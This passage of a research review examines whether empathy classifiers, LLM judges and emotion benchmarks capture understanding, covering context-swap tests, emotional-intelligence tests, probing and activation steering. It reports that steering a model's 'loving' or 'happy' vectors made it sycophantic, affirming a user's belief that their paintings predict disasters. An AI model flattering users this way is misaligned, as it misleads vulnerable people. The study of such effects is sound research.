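The classifier nearly always found empathy, except on Interpretations. There, it recognised "I feel the same way" almost every time, so the other two phrases, "I know how you feel" and "I understand how you feel", must account for most of the failures. If each phrase went into about a third of the conversations, the classifier recognised those two roughly 55 per cent of the time in casual chats and 17 per cent in technical support. Under EPITOME's manual they should be graded weak, a grade that retrained versions of the classifier never predicted correctly. The difference between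 casual chats and technical support means that the surrounding text had some influence, although that text could be the rest of the reply rather than the post.

Lee and colleagues don't report how often the classifier found empathy in these conversations before they inserted anything, and they didn't ask people to grade the altered replies. "I'm sorry" is a sensible thing to write to someone whose installation has failed, and an annotator following EPITOME's manual might well call it a weak Emotional Reaction. Some of the 992 classifications counted as errors may therefore be correct.

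### Removing the post from EPITOME

Sharma and colleagues had already tried a simpler test in 2020. They retrained their classifier without the part that reads the seeker's post and compared it with the full version:

| Scale | Source | Accuracy, with post (%) | Accuracy, without (%) | Macro-F1, with post | Macro-F1, without |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotional Reactions | Reddit | 79.4 | 79.2 | 0.745 | 0.715 |
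| Interpretations | Reddit | 84.0 | 83.6 | 0.626 | 0.624 |
| Explorations | Reddit | 92.6 | 91.7 | 0.726 | 0.646 |
| Emotional Reactions | TalkLife | 79.9 | 79.4 | 0.743 | 0.735 |
| Interpretations | TalkLife | 87.5 | 86.0 | 0.675 | 0.632 |
| Explorations | TalkLife | 86.9 | 86.2 | 0.735 | 0.708 |

On Reddit, accuracy fell by about two replies out of 617 for Emotional Reactions, three for Interpretations and six for Explorations. Macro-F1 fell by 0.030, 0.002 and 0.080, respectively.

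The drop of 0.080 may come from a few of the roughly 19 weak Explorations in the Reddit test set. When Sharma and colleagues kept the post but removed the rationales, macro-F1 on this scale fell to 0.644, and when they removed the extra training on forum text instead, it fell to 0.653. All three changes lowered the score by about the same amount, and the researchers used a single random seed throughout, so it's hard to credit the post in particular.

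These results also help explain why Lee and colleagues' program had a low macro-F1. On Emotional Reactions, the retrained EPITOME classifier scored 0.715 without the post, while their similarity program scored 0.595. Most of the program's disadvantage on that scale therefore comes from its crude method rather than missing context.

A careful human reader might also judge replies almost as accurately without the post. Supporters on a forum nearly always respond to what the seeker wrote, so a reader can infer from a reply like "That must be terrible" that the post described something bad. The training data contains few, if any, condolences for good news, so a classifier is unlikely to learn that they would be wrong.

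### A shortcut, or a label that rewards wording?

One explanation for these results is that the classifier takes a shortcut by judging only the wording of a reply, so it agrees with the annotators only when replies fit their posts. Another is that EPITOME's grades are based on wording, in which case a classifier that ignores the post is applying them correctly.

EPITOME's instructions give some support to both answers. Annotators saw every reply with its post and needed the post to check whether the reply paraphrased the seeker's experiences. But "I understand how you feel" counts as a weak Interpretation even if the supporter has understood nothing, and an annotator could usually recognise warmth or concern from the reply alone.

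Sharma and colleagues found that the classifier misclassified offers such as "Do you want to talk?" as Explorations and "You are not alone" as a strong Interpretation. A person could avoid both mistakes without seeing the post, so they are evidence of poor reading in general rather than of a specific failure to consider the situation.

Counselling researchers had the same problem with human raters. In the late 1970s, Rennie, Burke and Toukmanian, in *Counsellor Communication Style as a Determinant of Rater-Perceived Empathy*, erased the clients' voices from recordings of 64 counsellors. Four trained raters scored the counsellors' empathy from the full recordings and later from the edited ones. The two sets of average scores correlated at 0.61, close to the 0.68 that the psychologist Charles Truax found in 1966.

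A correlation of 0.61 is high for averaged ratings with reliabilities of only 0.65 and 0.69. Dividing it by the square root of the product of the reliabilities, the usual correction for unreliable measures, gives about 0.91. The raters also seem to have used similar cues in both versions. In each, the best predictor of a high score was how often the counsellor invited the client to talk openly.

The raters could hear the counsellors' tone of voice, which forum readers can't. A counsellor who reflects a client's words also reveals some of what the client said. Even so, the study makes it plausible that trained people grade a reply's style more than how well it fits the situation.

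By contrast, an experiment in *An Empirical Investigation of the Construct Validity of Empathic Understanding Ratings* (Avery, D'Augelli and Danish, 1976) found that experienced raters tended to score a therapist's response higher when they had not heard the client's preceding statement. Hearing the client may have helped raters notice responses that sounded understanding but missed the point. Both findings can be true, since context could lower many scores without changing their order much.

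To test which explanation holds for EPITOME, annotators and the classifier could grade replies paired with posts that don't fit them. If only the annotators lower their grades, the classifier is relying on the wording of the reply. If neither does, the labels themselves are based on wording, and fixing that requires a new annotation manual rather than a better model. Annotators could also grade the same replies with no post, which would show how much they use the post in ordinary cases.

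Some labelling schemes, such as the appraisal-based condolence ratings that Lahnala and colleagues reused, make the situation harder to ignore. *Sentient Agent as a Judge* (2025) includes a scheme that separates "shallow empathy", such as sensing someone's tiredness, from empathy that restates the person's problem. An annotator needs the original message to tell whether a detail in the reply restates the problem or invents one. If a program that saw only the reply did just as well on labels like these, the shortcut explanation would be stronger.

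In a trial, Sharma and colleagues gave three computer-science students feedback on replies that the classifier had graded low. The feedback suggested ready-made phrases, such as "This must be terrible". After the students rewrote the replies, the average total score rose from 0.8 to 3.0 out of 6. Some of the rewriting was thoughtful, but if the score follows wording, the students could have gained much of that increase by pasting in the suggestions.

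### Changing the context for current models

A prompted language model receives the post and the reply together. Any recent model can classify a promotion as normally good news, but it may not use that information when it grades the reply. Several studies from 2025 and 2026 change the context given to such models, but none keeps the reply fixed, swaps the seeker's post and checks whether the empathy label changes.

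Zhang, Zhan and colleagues (2026) come closest to testing this in *EMPA*. In 251 cases, they kept the dialogue and reply identical and changed only the description of what the person needed, for example to favour everyday language over analysis. All the replies had suited the original needs, so their scores should have fallen. An LLM judge that scored replies directly, without a rubric, lowered 29.1 per cent of the scores and left 52.2 per cent unchanged. The researchers' own method lowered 72.5 per cent. It has a judge collect evidence against a rubric, then calculates how far the reply moves the person in the direction they need.

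Zhang and colleagues also replaced 98 replies with platitudes, motivational slogans or psychological jargon. The direct judge's scores rose by an average of 1.65 points, while the rubric-based method's scores fell by 4.36.

These results would be worrying for anyone using a simple LLM judge, but the paper is unclear about what produced them. The researchers attribute the figures to a direct LLM judge in their results table, but in the text they attribute them to one component of their own method, which measures only the strength of a reply's effect. The comparison also favours their method, because they selected replies that it had already scored above zero. Some of those scores would probably have fallen on a second scoring anyway, and the median drop was only 0.17.

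Other studies suggest ways in which a model might mishandle context:

- **It may keep its own standard.** Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges that label requests as safe or unsafe. Short explanations of unfamiliar slang raised F1 by an average of 0.06, so the judges could learn from context. But when the prompt redefined what counted as unsafe, they mostly kept to their earlier judgements. A model with a fixed idea of what empathy sounds like might do the same.
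- **It may accept a false description of the seeker.** Oram, Bhushan and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Emotion Consistency Analysis of Large Language Models in Emotional Conversational Contexts*, showed three models a conversation and then exaggerated or played down the seeker's emotion. The models disagreed less often when the wording changed from a neutral question to "Clearly, the seeker is feeling..." They did worst on the played-down versions, though the researchers concede that a milder description may be compatible with the true emotion. All three models are small or old.
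- **Irrelevant text may distract it.** In *The Personalization Trap* (2025), long passages or unrelated chats placed before questions about emotion substantially lowered the scores of GPT-OSS 20B and Claude 3.5 Haiku. Alloula and colleagues found that irrelevant explanations barely affected their safety judges, but those explanations were short.

The designs of two more benchmarks would suit a test of empathy labels. *Chiaroscuro for Emotions* (2026) describes events that each affect two people differently, such as a marathon that one runner finishes and another abandons with cramp. *AEQ-Bench* (2026), which tests models that process speech, places the same recorded utterance in different situations that call for different replies.

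*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* (2025) removed 41 empathy keywords, and a detector trained on one model's internal activity worked as well as before. This doesn't show that the detector takes in the situation, because a model can work without particular words and still fail to account for whether a reply fits its post.

### A small test with empathy labels

Researchers could run the missing test cheaply. They would write pairs of posts, attach the same reply to both, and ask a model to grade each combination under EPITOME's manual. For example:

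| Fixed reply | First post | Second post | Expected change |
|---|---|---|---|
| "That's terrible, I'm sorry." | "They gave the promotion to someone else again." | "I got promoted!" | Emotional Reactions: weak or strong to none |
| "This must be terrifying." | "I am about to have an anxiety attack." | "I slept through the night for the first time in months." | Interpretations: strong to none |
| "Are you feeling alone right now?" | "I am about to have an anxiety attack." | "I feel so alone right now." | Explorations: strong to none, because the post already answers the question |
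| "I understand how you feel." | "I failed my driving test again." | "My landlord is selling the flat." | Interpretations: no change from weak |

A baseline given only the reply must give both versions the same grade. When the grade should change, the baseline can get at most one version right, so its accuracy on these pairs can't exceed 50 per cent. A model that uses the post should get both versions right in many of those pairs.

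Alloula and colleagues measure context-sensitivity with a flip rate, the share of items on which the model's answer changes. The flip rate is useful here too, but a model that answers at random also flips often. Pairs like the last one in the table can be used to check for this, since their grades should stay the same. Some flips will be noise, so a rate of about 5 per cent on these pairs would not be concerning. That is similar to GPT-6 Luna's rate on repeated emotion prompts.

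With 150 pairs that should change and 50 that shouldn't, a model that got 80 per cent of the first group completely right would have a margin of error of about six points either way. That margin is small enough to distinguish the model from the baseline, but too large to rank models that perform similarly.

The expected changes in the table are only predictions, so several trained annotators should grade every combination independently, and the model should be scored against their grades. If the annotators still give credit to "That's terrible, I'm sorry" as a reply to news of a promotion, a model that does the same is following the manual as people understand it.

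Current models would probably detect the most absurd mismatches, so the test also needs harder items. One could pair the same condolence with the bereaved poster's message, in which a promotion again calls for sympathy. Researchers should also run a second prompt that tells the model to give credit only if the reply fits the post. A model that passes with this instruction and fails without it can take in the situation but doesn't do so by default.

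## What would show that a model understands emotion?

If a model passed the mismatched-reply test, people could still disagree about whether it understood the seeker, partly because they disagree about what "empathy" means. Researchers have found stronger evidence than reply labels by asking models to guess the emotions people said they felt, giving models emotional-intelligence tests written for humans, and altering the internal activity that seems to represent particular emotions. The results make it hard to believe that large models only match phrases. They don't show that models feel anything, and skill at working out emotions has not reliably made models better at replying.

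### Three views of understanding and empathy

On the inference view, understanding emotion means reasoning about it correctly. Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025), in *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, ask whether a model's responses are consistent with accurate knowledge of the causes and consequences of emotions and of how people express and regulate them. They note that this ability is sometimes called cognitive empathy, and treat it as necessary for a chatbot to seem empathic. A model would understand the bereaved poster if it could explain why the promotion hurts, predict which other good news might hurt in the same way, and do as well with people in very different situations.

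The experiments in *Human-like Affective Cognition in Foundation Models* (2024) fit this view closely. Models and people read about an event and inferred the outcome, the person's emotion, or how the person appraised what happened, whichever was missing. When inferring whether an outcome suited someone's goals, GPT-4 agreed with people 88.6 per cent of the time, and people agreed with one another 86.1 per cent. Reasoning in several directions is harder to fake with a stock association, such as linking funerals with sadness.

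The feeling view also requires a model to share the emotion. Curry and Cercas Curry (2022), in *Computer says "No"*, hold that an empathetic system would have to identify another's emotion correctly and feel it, and they say no AI system can do either. Cuadra, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *The Illusion of Empathy?*, write that chatbots "display" empathy rather than "express" it, because expressing something means getting out what is already inside. They also cite Sober and Wilson's strict definition, under which you empathise with someone's sadness only if they are sad, you believe they are, and this makes you feel sad for them. A model's text might be evidence of something like that belief, but it can't establish that the model feels sad.

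*Heartificial Intelligence* (2025) used self-report questionnaires to look for affective empathy in models and tested cognitive empathy separately. A model that has read how people describe their feelings can give the same answers as a person without having any feelings, so the questionnaires can't show whether it has affective empathy.

On the reception view, a model should be judged by how people receive its replies, and its inner state can be set aside. *AttuneBench* (Lubrano, Sayed and colleagues, 2026) measures emotional intelligence through observable behaviour in conversation, including whether a model can predict what kind of response a particular person wants. In *Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented*, Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026) focus on behaviour because they believe models have no subjective experience, which leaves observable competence as the best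 thing to measure. Barrett-Lennard's account of therapy gives another reason to focus on behaviour, since he expected clients' sense of being understood to be most closely tied to outcomes.

The three views allow different conclusions from the same benchmark:

| View | What a high score for labelling replies supports | What would support more |
|---|---|---|
| Inference | The model can apply a definition of empathy, perhaps with some grasp of the situation | Correct inferences, explanations and predictions in unfamiliar situations |
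| Feeling | The model recognises displays of empathy | Evidence that the system feels, which text can't provide |
| Reception | The model recognises what trained raters value | Reactions from the people who receive its replies |

Much of the dispute between the inference and feeling views is about the word "empathy". Both sides could agree that a model has correctly inferred why someone is crying and feels nothing about it, and disagree only about whether to call that empathy.

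Other parts of the dispute are factual. Curry and Cercas Curry suggest that people recognise emotions in others partly by drawing on their own. If that were the only way, a system without feelings should fail in unfamiliar situations. Their claim that no AI can identify emotions correctly is also testable, and it looks much weaker now than it did in 2022. Whether a model feels anything is a factual question too, but there is no agreed test. The factual disagreement between the inference and reception views is about whether working out someone's feelings leads to better replies.

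Curry and Cercas Curry point out that a friend decides whether an emotion is warranted before encouraging or soothing it. This part of their case doesn't depend on feeling. In one of their examples, someone is proud of a nephew's maths results, but the nephew cheated. A model could name the pride correctly and still be wrong to encourage it. Tests that only involve naming an emotion would miss this mistake.

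### Guessing the word people used about themselves

EPITOME's annotators never learned what the seekers felt. *Fluent but Unfeeling*, a 2026 conference paper by Shu, Joshi and colleagues, introduces EXPRESS, a dataset that records this in the seekers' own words. The researchers searched Reddit for posts in which people named their own emotion, in phrases such as "I feel sad", and replaced the emotion word with a blank for the model to fill. The dataset has about 33,700 posts, averaging 259 words each, from 6,930 communities, and the missing words cover 251 different emotions.

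In one post, the author describes feeling "____" after getting a part in a film. The missing word is "afraid", because the director doesn't know that the author can't act. As with the bereaved poster's promotion, the event alone would suggest the wrong emotion, but this author gives a clue by mentioning being scared later in the post.

Shu and colleagues score the answers in three ways. The first and strictest score is the share of blanks filled with exactly the right word. For the other two, they convert each word into ten yes-or-no values, which record whether people associate it with each of eight basic emotions (anger, anticipation, disgust, fear, joy, sadness, surprise and trust) and with positive or negative sentiment. "Furious" and "angry" have the same ten values, so either counts as a match for the other. The second score is the share of answers in which all ten values match, and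 the third is an F1 score that gives credit for partial matches.

| System, without examples | Exact word (%) | All ten values (%) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 31.3 | 38.8 | 0.711 |
| RoBERTa-base | 31.8 | 36.9 | 0.658 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 26.4 | 33.8 | 0.675 |
| Flan-T5-XXL | 10.2 | 16.7 | 0.532 |
| Random values | – | 0.1 | 0.322 |

Four examples from similar posts raised GPT-4o's share of exact words to 36.4 per cent. Asking models to reason step by step lowered most scores.

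RoBERTa-base, the small 2019 model behind the EPITOME classifier, did slightly better than GPT-4o at finding the exact word. It can't follow instructions, but it was originally trained to fill in blanks. The exact-word score therefore seems to depend heavily on knowing which word people tend to type in a given gap. The score also counts near-synonyms as errors, such as when the larger models answered "grateful" where the author had written "thankful". Other errors changed the meaning more. The models often wrote "afraid" for "terrified", and they overused "anxious" and "frustrated" where people had chosen more specific words, such as "restless" or "demoralized".

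To see how bad the errors were, Shu and colleagues took 213 posts for which GPT-4o's word and the author's had different basic-emotion values. Three experts on emotion read each post and judged which word was better, without knowing which one came from GPT-4o. By majority vote, they preferred GPT-4o's word for 97 posts and the author's for 89. They judged the words equally good for five posts and reached no majority on the other 22. The experts agreed only weakly with one another (kappa = 0.21).

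Experts found many of GPT-4o's wrong answers plausible, so its score of 39 per cent doesn't mean that it misread the other 61 per cent of people. When the experts chose the author's word, they most often said that it fitted other clues in the post, but when they chose GPT-4o's, they more often said that it was specific or matched the definition of an emotion. This suggests that GPT-4o sometimes gave the textbook emotion for a situation and missed what the author had revealed about it.

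EXPRESS has a leakage problem because the missing word in each question appears in the original public post, which a model trained on Reddit may have read. The 14 models in the study also date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems.

Lubrano and colleagues tested newer models on emotions that people reported as they felt them. Eleven participants held 200 conversations with chatbots and could mark any shift in their mood by choosing from 20 words. Eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, then read the conversations and predicted the tags. Ten of them had an F1 between 0.133 and 0.141, and the other scored 0.106. Partial credit for similar emotions raised the best score only to 0.278. The task may be close to impossible, and a friend reading the transcript might not do much better, because participants tagged their moods only when they wanted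 to and the list included near-synonyms such as "jittery" and "nervous".

### Emotional-intelligence tests written for people

Schlegel and colleagues gave six models five tests that psychologists had designed for humans. In a typical question, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the test-taker decides whether Alfonso is most likely to feel joy, hope, regret, relief or sadness. The models, which included GPT-4, o1 and DeepSeek V3, took every test ten times in December 2024 and January 2025. The models averaged 81 per cent, compared with 56 per cent for the people in the original validation studies. The last column below is calculated from the number of options and the scoring rules.

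| Test | Task | Models (%) | People (%) | Guessing (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEU | Say what someone feels, or what caused it | 78 | 60 | 20 |
| GEMOK-Blends | Name the two emotions in a longer story | 85 | 67 | 20 |
| STEM | Choose the most effective action for someone | 78 | 52 | 25 |
| GECo Regulation | Choose two thoughts you would have | 86 | 56 | 50 |
| GECo Management | Choose how you would respond to a colleague or client | 75 | 45 | 20 |

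The comparison on GECo Regulation is less impressive than it looks. Test-takers choose two of four thoughts, two of which are healthy, and get half a mark for each healthy one. Random choices would earn 50 per cent on average, and people scored only 56. They may well know which thoughts are healthier, but the question is what they *would* think, and people do brood and blame themselves, while a model has no such habits to report. The STEU and GEMOK-Blends are about someone else's feelings, so they make a fairer comparison. The models led by 18 points on each.

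The answer keys also favour anyone who has read a lot of psychology. The STEU's correct answers come from appraisal theory, which predicts emotions from how a person evaluates an event, and those for GECo Management come from a theory of conflict management. A model that has learned from psychology textbooks has an advantage over the students who made up much of the human samples. On the inference view, such knowledge is part of understanding, though applying a general theory to Alfonso is easier than working out what an actual person has left unsaid.

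Models may also have seen the questions in training, since the STEU, STEM and GEMOK-Blends items are available online. The models did best on the GECo Regulation items, which are protected by copyright. This is weak evidence that leakage isn't the whole explanation, partly because that test is scored generously.

Schlegel and colleagues then had GPT-4 write new versions of all five tests, and checked that the scenarios were not paraphrases of the old ones. Across 467 human participants, the new and original tests were equally difficult on average, but some differed widely. On the short form of the STEM, people scored 93 per cent on GPT-4's version and 69 per cent on the original. People's scores on the two sets of tests correlated at 0.46. Writing a usable question requires some idea of what makes one answer better than another, so this is better evidence of understanding than answering alone,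 though GPT-4's questions were evidently less subtle than the originals in at least one test.

Later tests use new questions and more demanding situations. EmoBench has 400 handwritten questions in English and Chinese, according to *Affective Computing in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024). *From Emotion Classification to Emotional Reasoning* (2026) explains that models have to infer what someone feels and why, and that some questions concern people who would react differently to the same event.

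FACET, the test that Lv and colleagues built, has 480 items in both languages and covers hidden emotions as well as obvious ones. It also includes open-ended conversations, which the researchers scored by comparing models in pairs and calculating an Elo rating, as in chess. These are the English results for four of the nine models:

| Model | Apparent emotions (%) | Hidden emotions (%) | All questions with set answers (%) | Conversation (Elo) |
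|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 59.7 | 38.3 | 57.4 | 1,041 |
| GPT-5 | 60.3 | 31.9 | 53.8 | 949 |
| Kimi K2 | 47.5 | 23.3 | 46.9 | 1,263 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 46.9 | 25.8 | 44.0 | 1,164 |

Every model did worse on hidden emotions. In one item, a senior employee calls a junior colleague's proposal immature without saying what is wrong with it. The colleague replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" The answer key lists aversion or dissatisfaction, but most models chose grievance. The researchers think the models mistook restrained resistance for hurt, although a person could defend either answer. GPT-5 scored 57.6 per cent on hidden emotions in Chinese and 31.9 per cent in English. The items are the same in both languages, so the hints may depend on conventions that translation doesn't preserve.

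FACET also provides evidence on whether recognising emotions leads to better replies. If it does, models that score higher on the set questions should have higher Elo ratings for conversation. Ranking all nine models on both gives a correlation of about −0.3 in each language. With so few models, that is compatible with no relationship, but it isn't evidence of a strong positive one. GPT-5 came second on the set questions in both languages, but ninth in Chinese conversation and eighth in English. In one scenario, a woman's husband comes home late to their anniversary dinner without a gift, though he had remembered the birthday of a colleague's wife. GPT-5 briefly validated her feelings, then listed solutions. Doubao, a Chinese model with a middling score on the set questions, pointed out what she had only implied, that he could remember a colleague's occasion and forget hers.

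Lv and colleagues suspect that training on human feedback teaches models to imitate emotional language without connecting it to their reasoning. That could be right, but they compared finished models, so they can't isolate the effect of any part of the training.

*AttuneBench* supports the same conclusion. After each turn, participants compared the chatbot's original reply, a revised one and a reply they had written themselves. The models then tried to predict the participants' preferences. Claude Opus 4.7 did best, getting 64.6 per cent of pairs right, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Yet it came last at predicting participants' yes-or-no answers about how they wanted the chatbot to behave. Five of the eleven models tended to rank the replies in the opposite order to the participants. Some of them may simply have ranked polished chatbot prose above participants' own replies, which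 would be a failure to predict what people want but not necessarily to recognise their feelings.

### Emotions that change as events unfold

Most of these questions describe a single moment, but someone who understands an emotion should also be able to say how it developed and what would change it. *Towards Dynamic Theory of Mind* (2025) introduced DynToM, a benchmark that follows people's mental states through a series of connected scenes. The best model scored 11 per cent below people. Models did better on the beginning and end of a story than on the middle, where accuracy fell as low as 26 per cent in longer stories.

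That result no longer shows what AI systems can't do. *Beyond Large Language Models* (2026) reports that MMEA, a purpose-built system, scored 96.48 per cent on 1,420 DynToM questions, well ahead of the best general-purpose model in the comparison. MMEA keeps a record of each character's beliefs, biases and mental states from scene to scene. Its advantage was larger on questions about why a mental state had changed. Keeping such a record probably suits DynToM's format especially well, so we can't judge from the score how MMEA would do with a real person's rambling account of a bad year.

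Other researchers track emotional change during the support conversation. *Detecting Emotional Dynamic Trajectories* (2025) presents models with 328 emotional situations and 1,152 disturbing events that interrupt the conversation, then measures the user's average emotional level and how much that level varies. The calculation treats emotion as a first-order Markov process, meaning the next emotional state depends only on the current one. This simplifies the mathematics but fits grief badly. The bereaved poster's reaction to a promotion depends on a death that may have happened long before, and on whom they used to call with good news.

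*EmoTrans* (2026) tests whether a model can detect a change in emotion, identify the emotions before and after it, explain the change from evidence, and predict the next emotion. The models it tests process more than text, but the same four steps would work for written conversations. Prediction is especially useful because a model can't do it just by summarising what the person has already said.

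### Looking inside the model

A right answer doesn't reveal how the model reached it. Researchers can investigate that more directly because they can record a model's internal activity, which is a long list of numbers for each piece of text at each layer of the network. The usual procedure has three stages:

1. Train a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the emotion from those numbers alone, without changing the model.
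2. Remove obvious keywords, or keep the words nearly constant and change the situation, to check whether the probe depends on vocabulary.
3. Alter the activity while the model is writing and see whether its behaviour changes. This is called steering.

Zhang and Zhong (2025), in *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, carried out the first stage on a large scale, training probes to sort about 400,000 short texts into six emotions and "neutral". At the input layer, before the model had combined the words into a sentence, the probes did no better than chance (14 per cent). A quarter of the way through the network, the probes reached 64 per cent in one model and 74 per cent in another.

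The probes also did better than the same models' written answers. For the smallest model, Qwen3-0.6B, accuracy was 72 per cent with a probe and 51 per cent with a zero-shot prompt. For Qwen3-8B, the gap was two points. Small models may contain information about emotion that their answers don't reflect. But the probes, like any trained classifier, could also pick up patterns in the labelling. Another model, Qwen3-32B, had supplied the labels and written or rewritten many of the texts, so some of what the probes detected may be patterns in how Qwen portrays emotions such as anger.

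*Detecting and Steering LLMs' Empathy in Action* went through all three stages with three small models. It defines empathy as willingness to put a task aside for someone in need. Two larger models wrote the training responses, instructed to prioritise either human wellbeing or efficiency. The probe was the average difference in activity between the two sets of responses. At its best layer in Phi-3, it separated the two sets perfectly, with or without the empathy keywords.

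Steering then added a multiple of this difference to the model's activity:

altered activity = original activity + α × empathy direction

A positive α should make the response more empathetic and a negative one less so. This worked in 65.3 per cent of cases for Qwen2.5-7B and 61.7 per cent for Phi-3. The third model, Dolphin, became more empathetic 94.4 per cent of the time with a positive α. With a negative α, it produced empty or repetitive text, which suggests that the direction affects more than empathy.

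The perfect detection rests on just 15 pairs of test responses. Even the most empathetic responses had negative scores on the Phi-3 probe, which suggested that the probe might be measuring a lack of focus on the task. If so, a response that merely strayed from the task might score as empathetic.

The most thorough study comes from the AI company Anthropic. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories about each of 171 emotions. For each emotion, they averaged the model's internal activity over the stories about it and subtracted the average across all emotions. They then removed patterns that also appeared in neutral text. This gave them a direction in the model's internal activity, or "emotion vector", for each emotion.

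The vectors were active even for messages that never named the emotion. The "sad" vector, for example, was active when a user wrote that their dog had died that morning and they didn't know what to do with his things. Sofroniew and colleagues also changed the situation in a message but kept almost all the words. In one message, a user feels great after taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for help getting more. When they raised the dose from 1,000 to 8,000 milligrams, a dangerous amount, the "terrified" vector became more active in the later layers, even though the user was cheerful.

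Another of their tests closely resembles the bereaved poster's promotion. A user says that their marriage has been either "really good" or "really hard" lately, then announces a big anniversary party in the same words. When the marriage had been hard, the "happy" vector in the later layers was less active during the party sentence and clearly less active just before the model began its reply. A program that only matched phrases would treat the two announcements alike. The difference is good evidence that the model combines an event with its background, at least in its internal activity.

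Steering with the vectors changed the model's behavior. In one scenario, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model disagreed politely and suggested sealing a dated painting to test the idea. With the "loving" vector strengthened, it told the user not to fear their "gift". Across similar scenarios, strengthening "loving", "happy" or "calm" made the model more sycophantic, and weakening them made it harsher. This is a problem for the reception view, because a user might well prefer the warmer reply.

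### From a representation to understanding

A probe can show that information is present in a model, but not that the model uses it. Its results can also be misleading about what information is present. Sofroniew and colleagues trained another probe to detect emotions that characters were hiding, and it was right 76 per cent of the time on test dialogues, compared with about 7 per cent for guessing. But when they ran it on ordinary documents, the passages it responded to most strongly contained little discernible emotion. The researchers concluded that it had probably learned quirks of the artificial dialogues. A probe tested on 15 artificial pairs is at least as vulnerable to this problem.

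Steering is better evidence, because it shows that changing the representation can change behaviour. But it changes the activity artificially, so it doesn't show how much the representation contributes to an ordinary reply. Some of the model's warmth may be a default that depends little on what the user feels. The "loving" vector rose at the start of the model's reply in all eight scenarios designed to separate the user's emotion from the model's, including one in which the user only shared a fact about honey.

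The emotion vectors also differ from human emotions in that they mostly represent whichever emotion helps to predict the next few words, whereas someone who has had terrible news stays sad while reading a cheerful sentence. The model can recover a person's state from earlier text when needed. The same vectors represent the emotions of the user, the assistant and characters in a story. Sofroniew and colleagues call the resulting behaviour "functional emotions" and say that their work doesn't address whether models have subjective experience. Luo Lab's *how emotions affect llms*, a commentary on the study, calls it debatable whether such findings can teach us anything about emotion in biological brains.

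None of this contradicts the inference view, since a model could reason well about emotions in a different way from people. But it may then make different mistakes. Across 105 of the test questions that Schlegel and colleagues used, the correlation between people's success rates and the models' was only 0.46. A model could still fail a question that almost everyone finds easy, so a high average is a weaker guarantee for a model than for a person.

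These studies also examined how models write and choose, not how they grade someone else's reply. Researchers could test grading by suppressing a model's representation of the poster's sadness while it grades "That's terrible, I'm sorry" as a response to the bereaved poster. If the grade fell, but stayed the same when they suppressed an unrelated emotion, the model would be using the poster's feelings to judge the reply. If the grade didn't change in either case, the model might represent the poster's grief but grade only the reply's wording.

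## Do the labels predict how the person seeking support feels and acts?

Studies that include the seeker's side mostly find only weak links between the empathy rated in a reply and how the seeker feels or responds. Experts' ratings of a reply barely match seekers' own ratings, and the empathy in a therapist's turn explains very little of what the client says next. A model could therefore grade a reply exactly as trained raters do, and the person who received it could still feel misunderstood. Ratings of a therapist's empathy predict treatment outcomes better, but they measure something different from a label on one forum reply.

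### Seekers' own ratings

The Perceived Empathy data, one of the four datasets that Kumar and colleagues re-rated, is unusual because it includes the views of the people seeking support. In the original study, 501 participants recorded themselves describing a complex personal situation, and either another participant or the chatbot Bing Chat wrote back. The 501 participants then rated how heard the reply made them feel. Later, 1,449 other people read the exchanges and estimated how each reply would make its recipient feel. Kumar and colleagues used only the replies that people had written.

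Seekers gave their own ratings on six of the nine scales. On those six, crowdworkers agreed with the seekers at a median weighted kappa of 0.33, and experts at 0.11. The study uses the experts' ratings as its standard, but they were a worse guide to how seekers felt than the crowdworkers' ratings, and neither was a good guide.

The study's main model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed with the experts at 0.45 to 0.63 on the questions about how a reply would make someone feel, and with the crowdworkers at no more than 0.13. Kumar and colleagues compare the seekers only with the experts and crowdworkers, but a model that agrees this closely with the experts may disagree with the seekers as much as the experts do.

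Kumar and colleagues suggest that the crowd's advantage may be artificial. Seekers and crowdworkers may both feel that they ought to be kind about a stranger's attempt to help, so both give high marks, and their ratings look alike even if they disagree about which replies are best. Weighted kappa is open to this problem because it falls when one group is stricter than the other, as its formula shows:

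weighted kappa = 2 × r × s₁ × s₂ / (s₁² + s₂² + d²)

Here r is the correlation between the two sets of ratings, s₁ and s₂ are their standard deviations, and d is the difference between their averages. Suppose the correlation is 0.33 and the standard deviations are equal. Kappa is then 0.33 if the averages are the same, 0.22 if they are one standard deviation apart, and 0.11 if they are two apart. Experts could therefore rank the replies just as the crowd did, with the same modest correlation with the seekers' ratings, and still get a kappa of 0.11 because they were much stricter.

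Reporting the correlations alongside the kappas would be an easy first test. If experts' and crowdworkers' ratings correlate equally well with seekers' ratings, generosity explains the difference. If the crowdworkers' correlation is higher, lay readers are noticing something that experts miss. To test whether politeness causes the generosity, researchers could mix in replies written for someone else's problem. Seekers who still said they felt understood would probably just be polite.

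High ratings can also be sincere. Someone who has just told a stranger about a painful situation may feel heard partly because the stranger replied at all, and a reader couldn't tell that from the reply's wording.

The same pattern appears in medicine. In *Patients' and Clinicians' Perceptions of Clinician-Expressed Empathy in Advanced Cancer Consultations*, patients rated their clinicians' empathy at 85 on average, while clinicians rated their own at 62. The two sets of ratings correlated at only 0.12. Only the patients' ratings were related to the patients' anxiety, satisfaction and emotional well-being after the consultation. This may be partly because patients in good spirits tend to answer every question more favourably.

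### Likes, replies and follows on TalkLife

Seekers' actions are harder to inflate than their words. Sharma and colleagues used their classifier to grade 235,000 interactions on TalkLife, then checked how the seekers had responded. They had filtered out social chatter, such as Christmas greetings, using a label that seekers attach to their own posts. They left out Reddit because it doesn't show whether the seeker liked a particular reply.

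Seekers gave 45 per cent more likes to strongly empathetic replies than to replies with no empathy. This pattern held for Emotional Reactions and Interpretations. Seekers were also 79 per cent more likely to follow the supporter within a day if the reply scored at least one point out of six.

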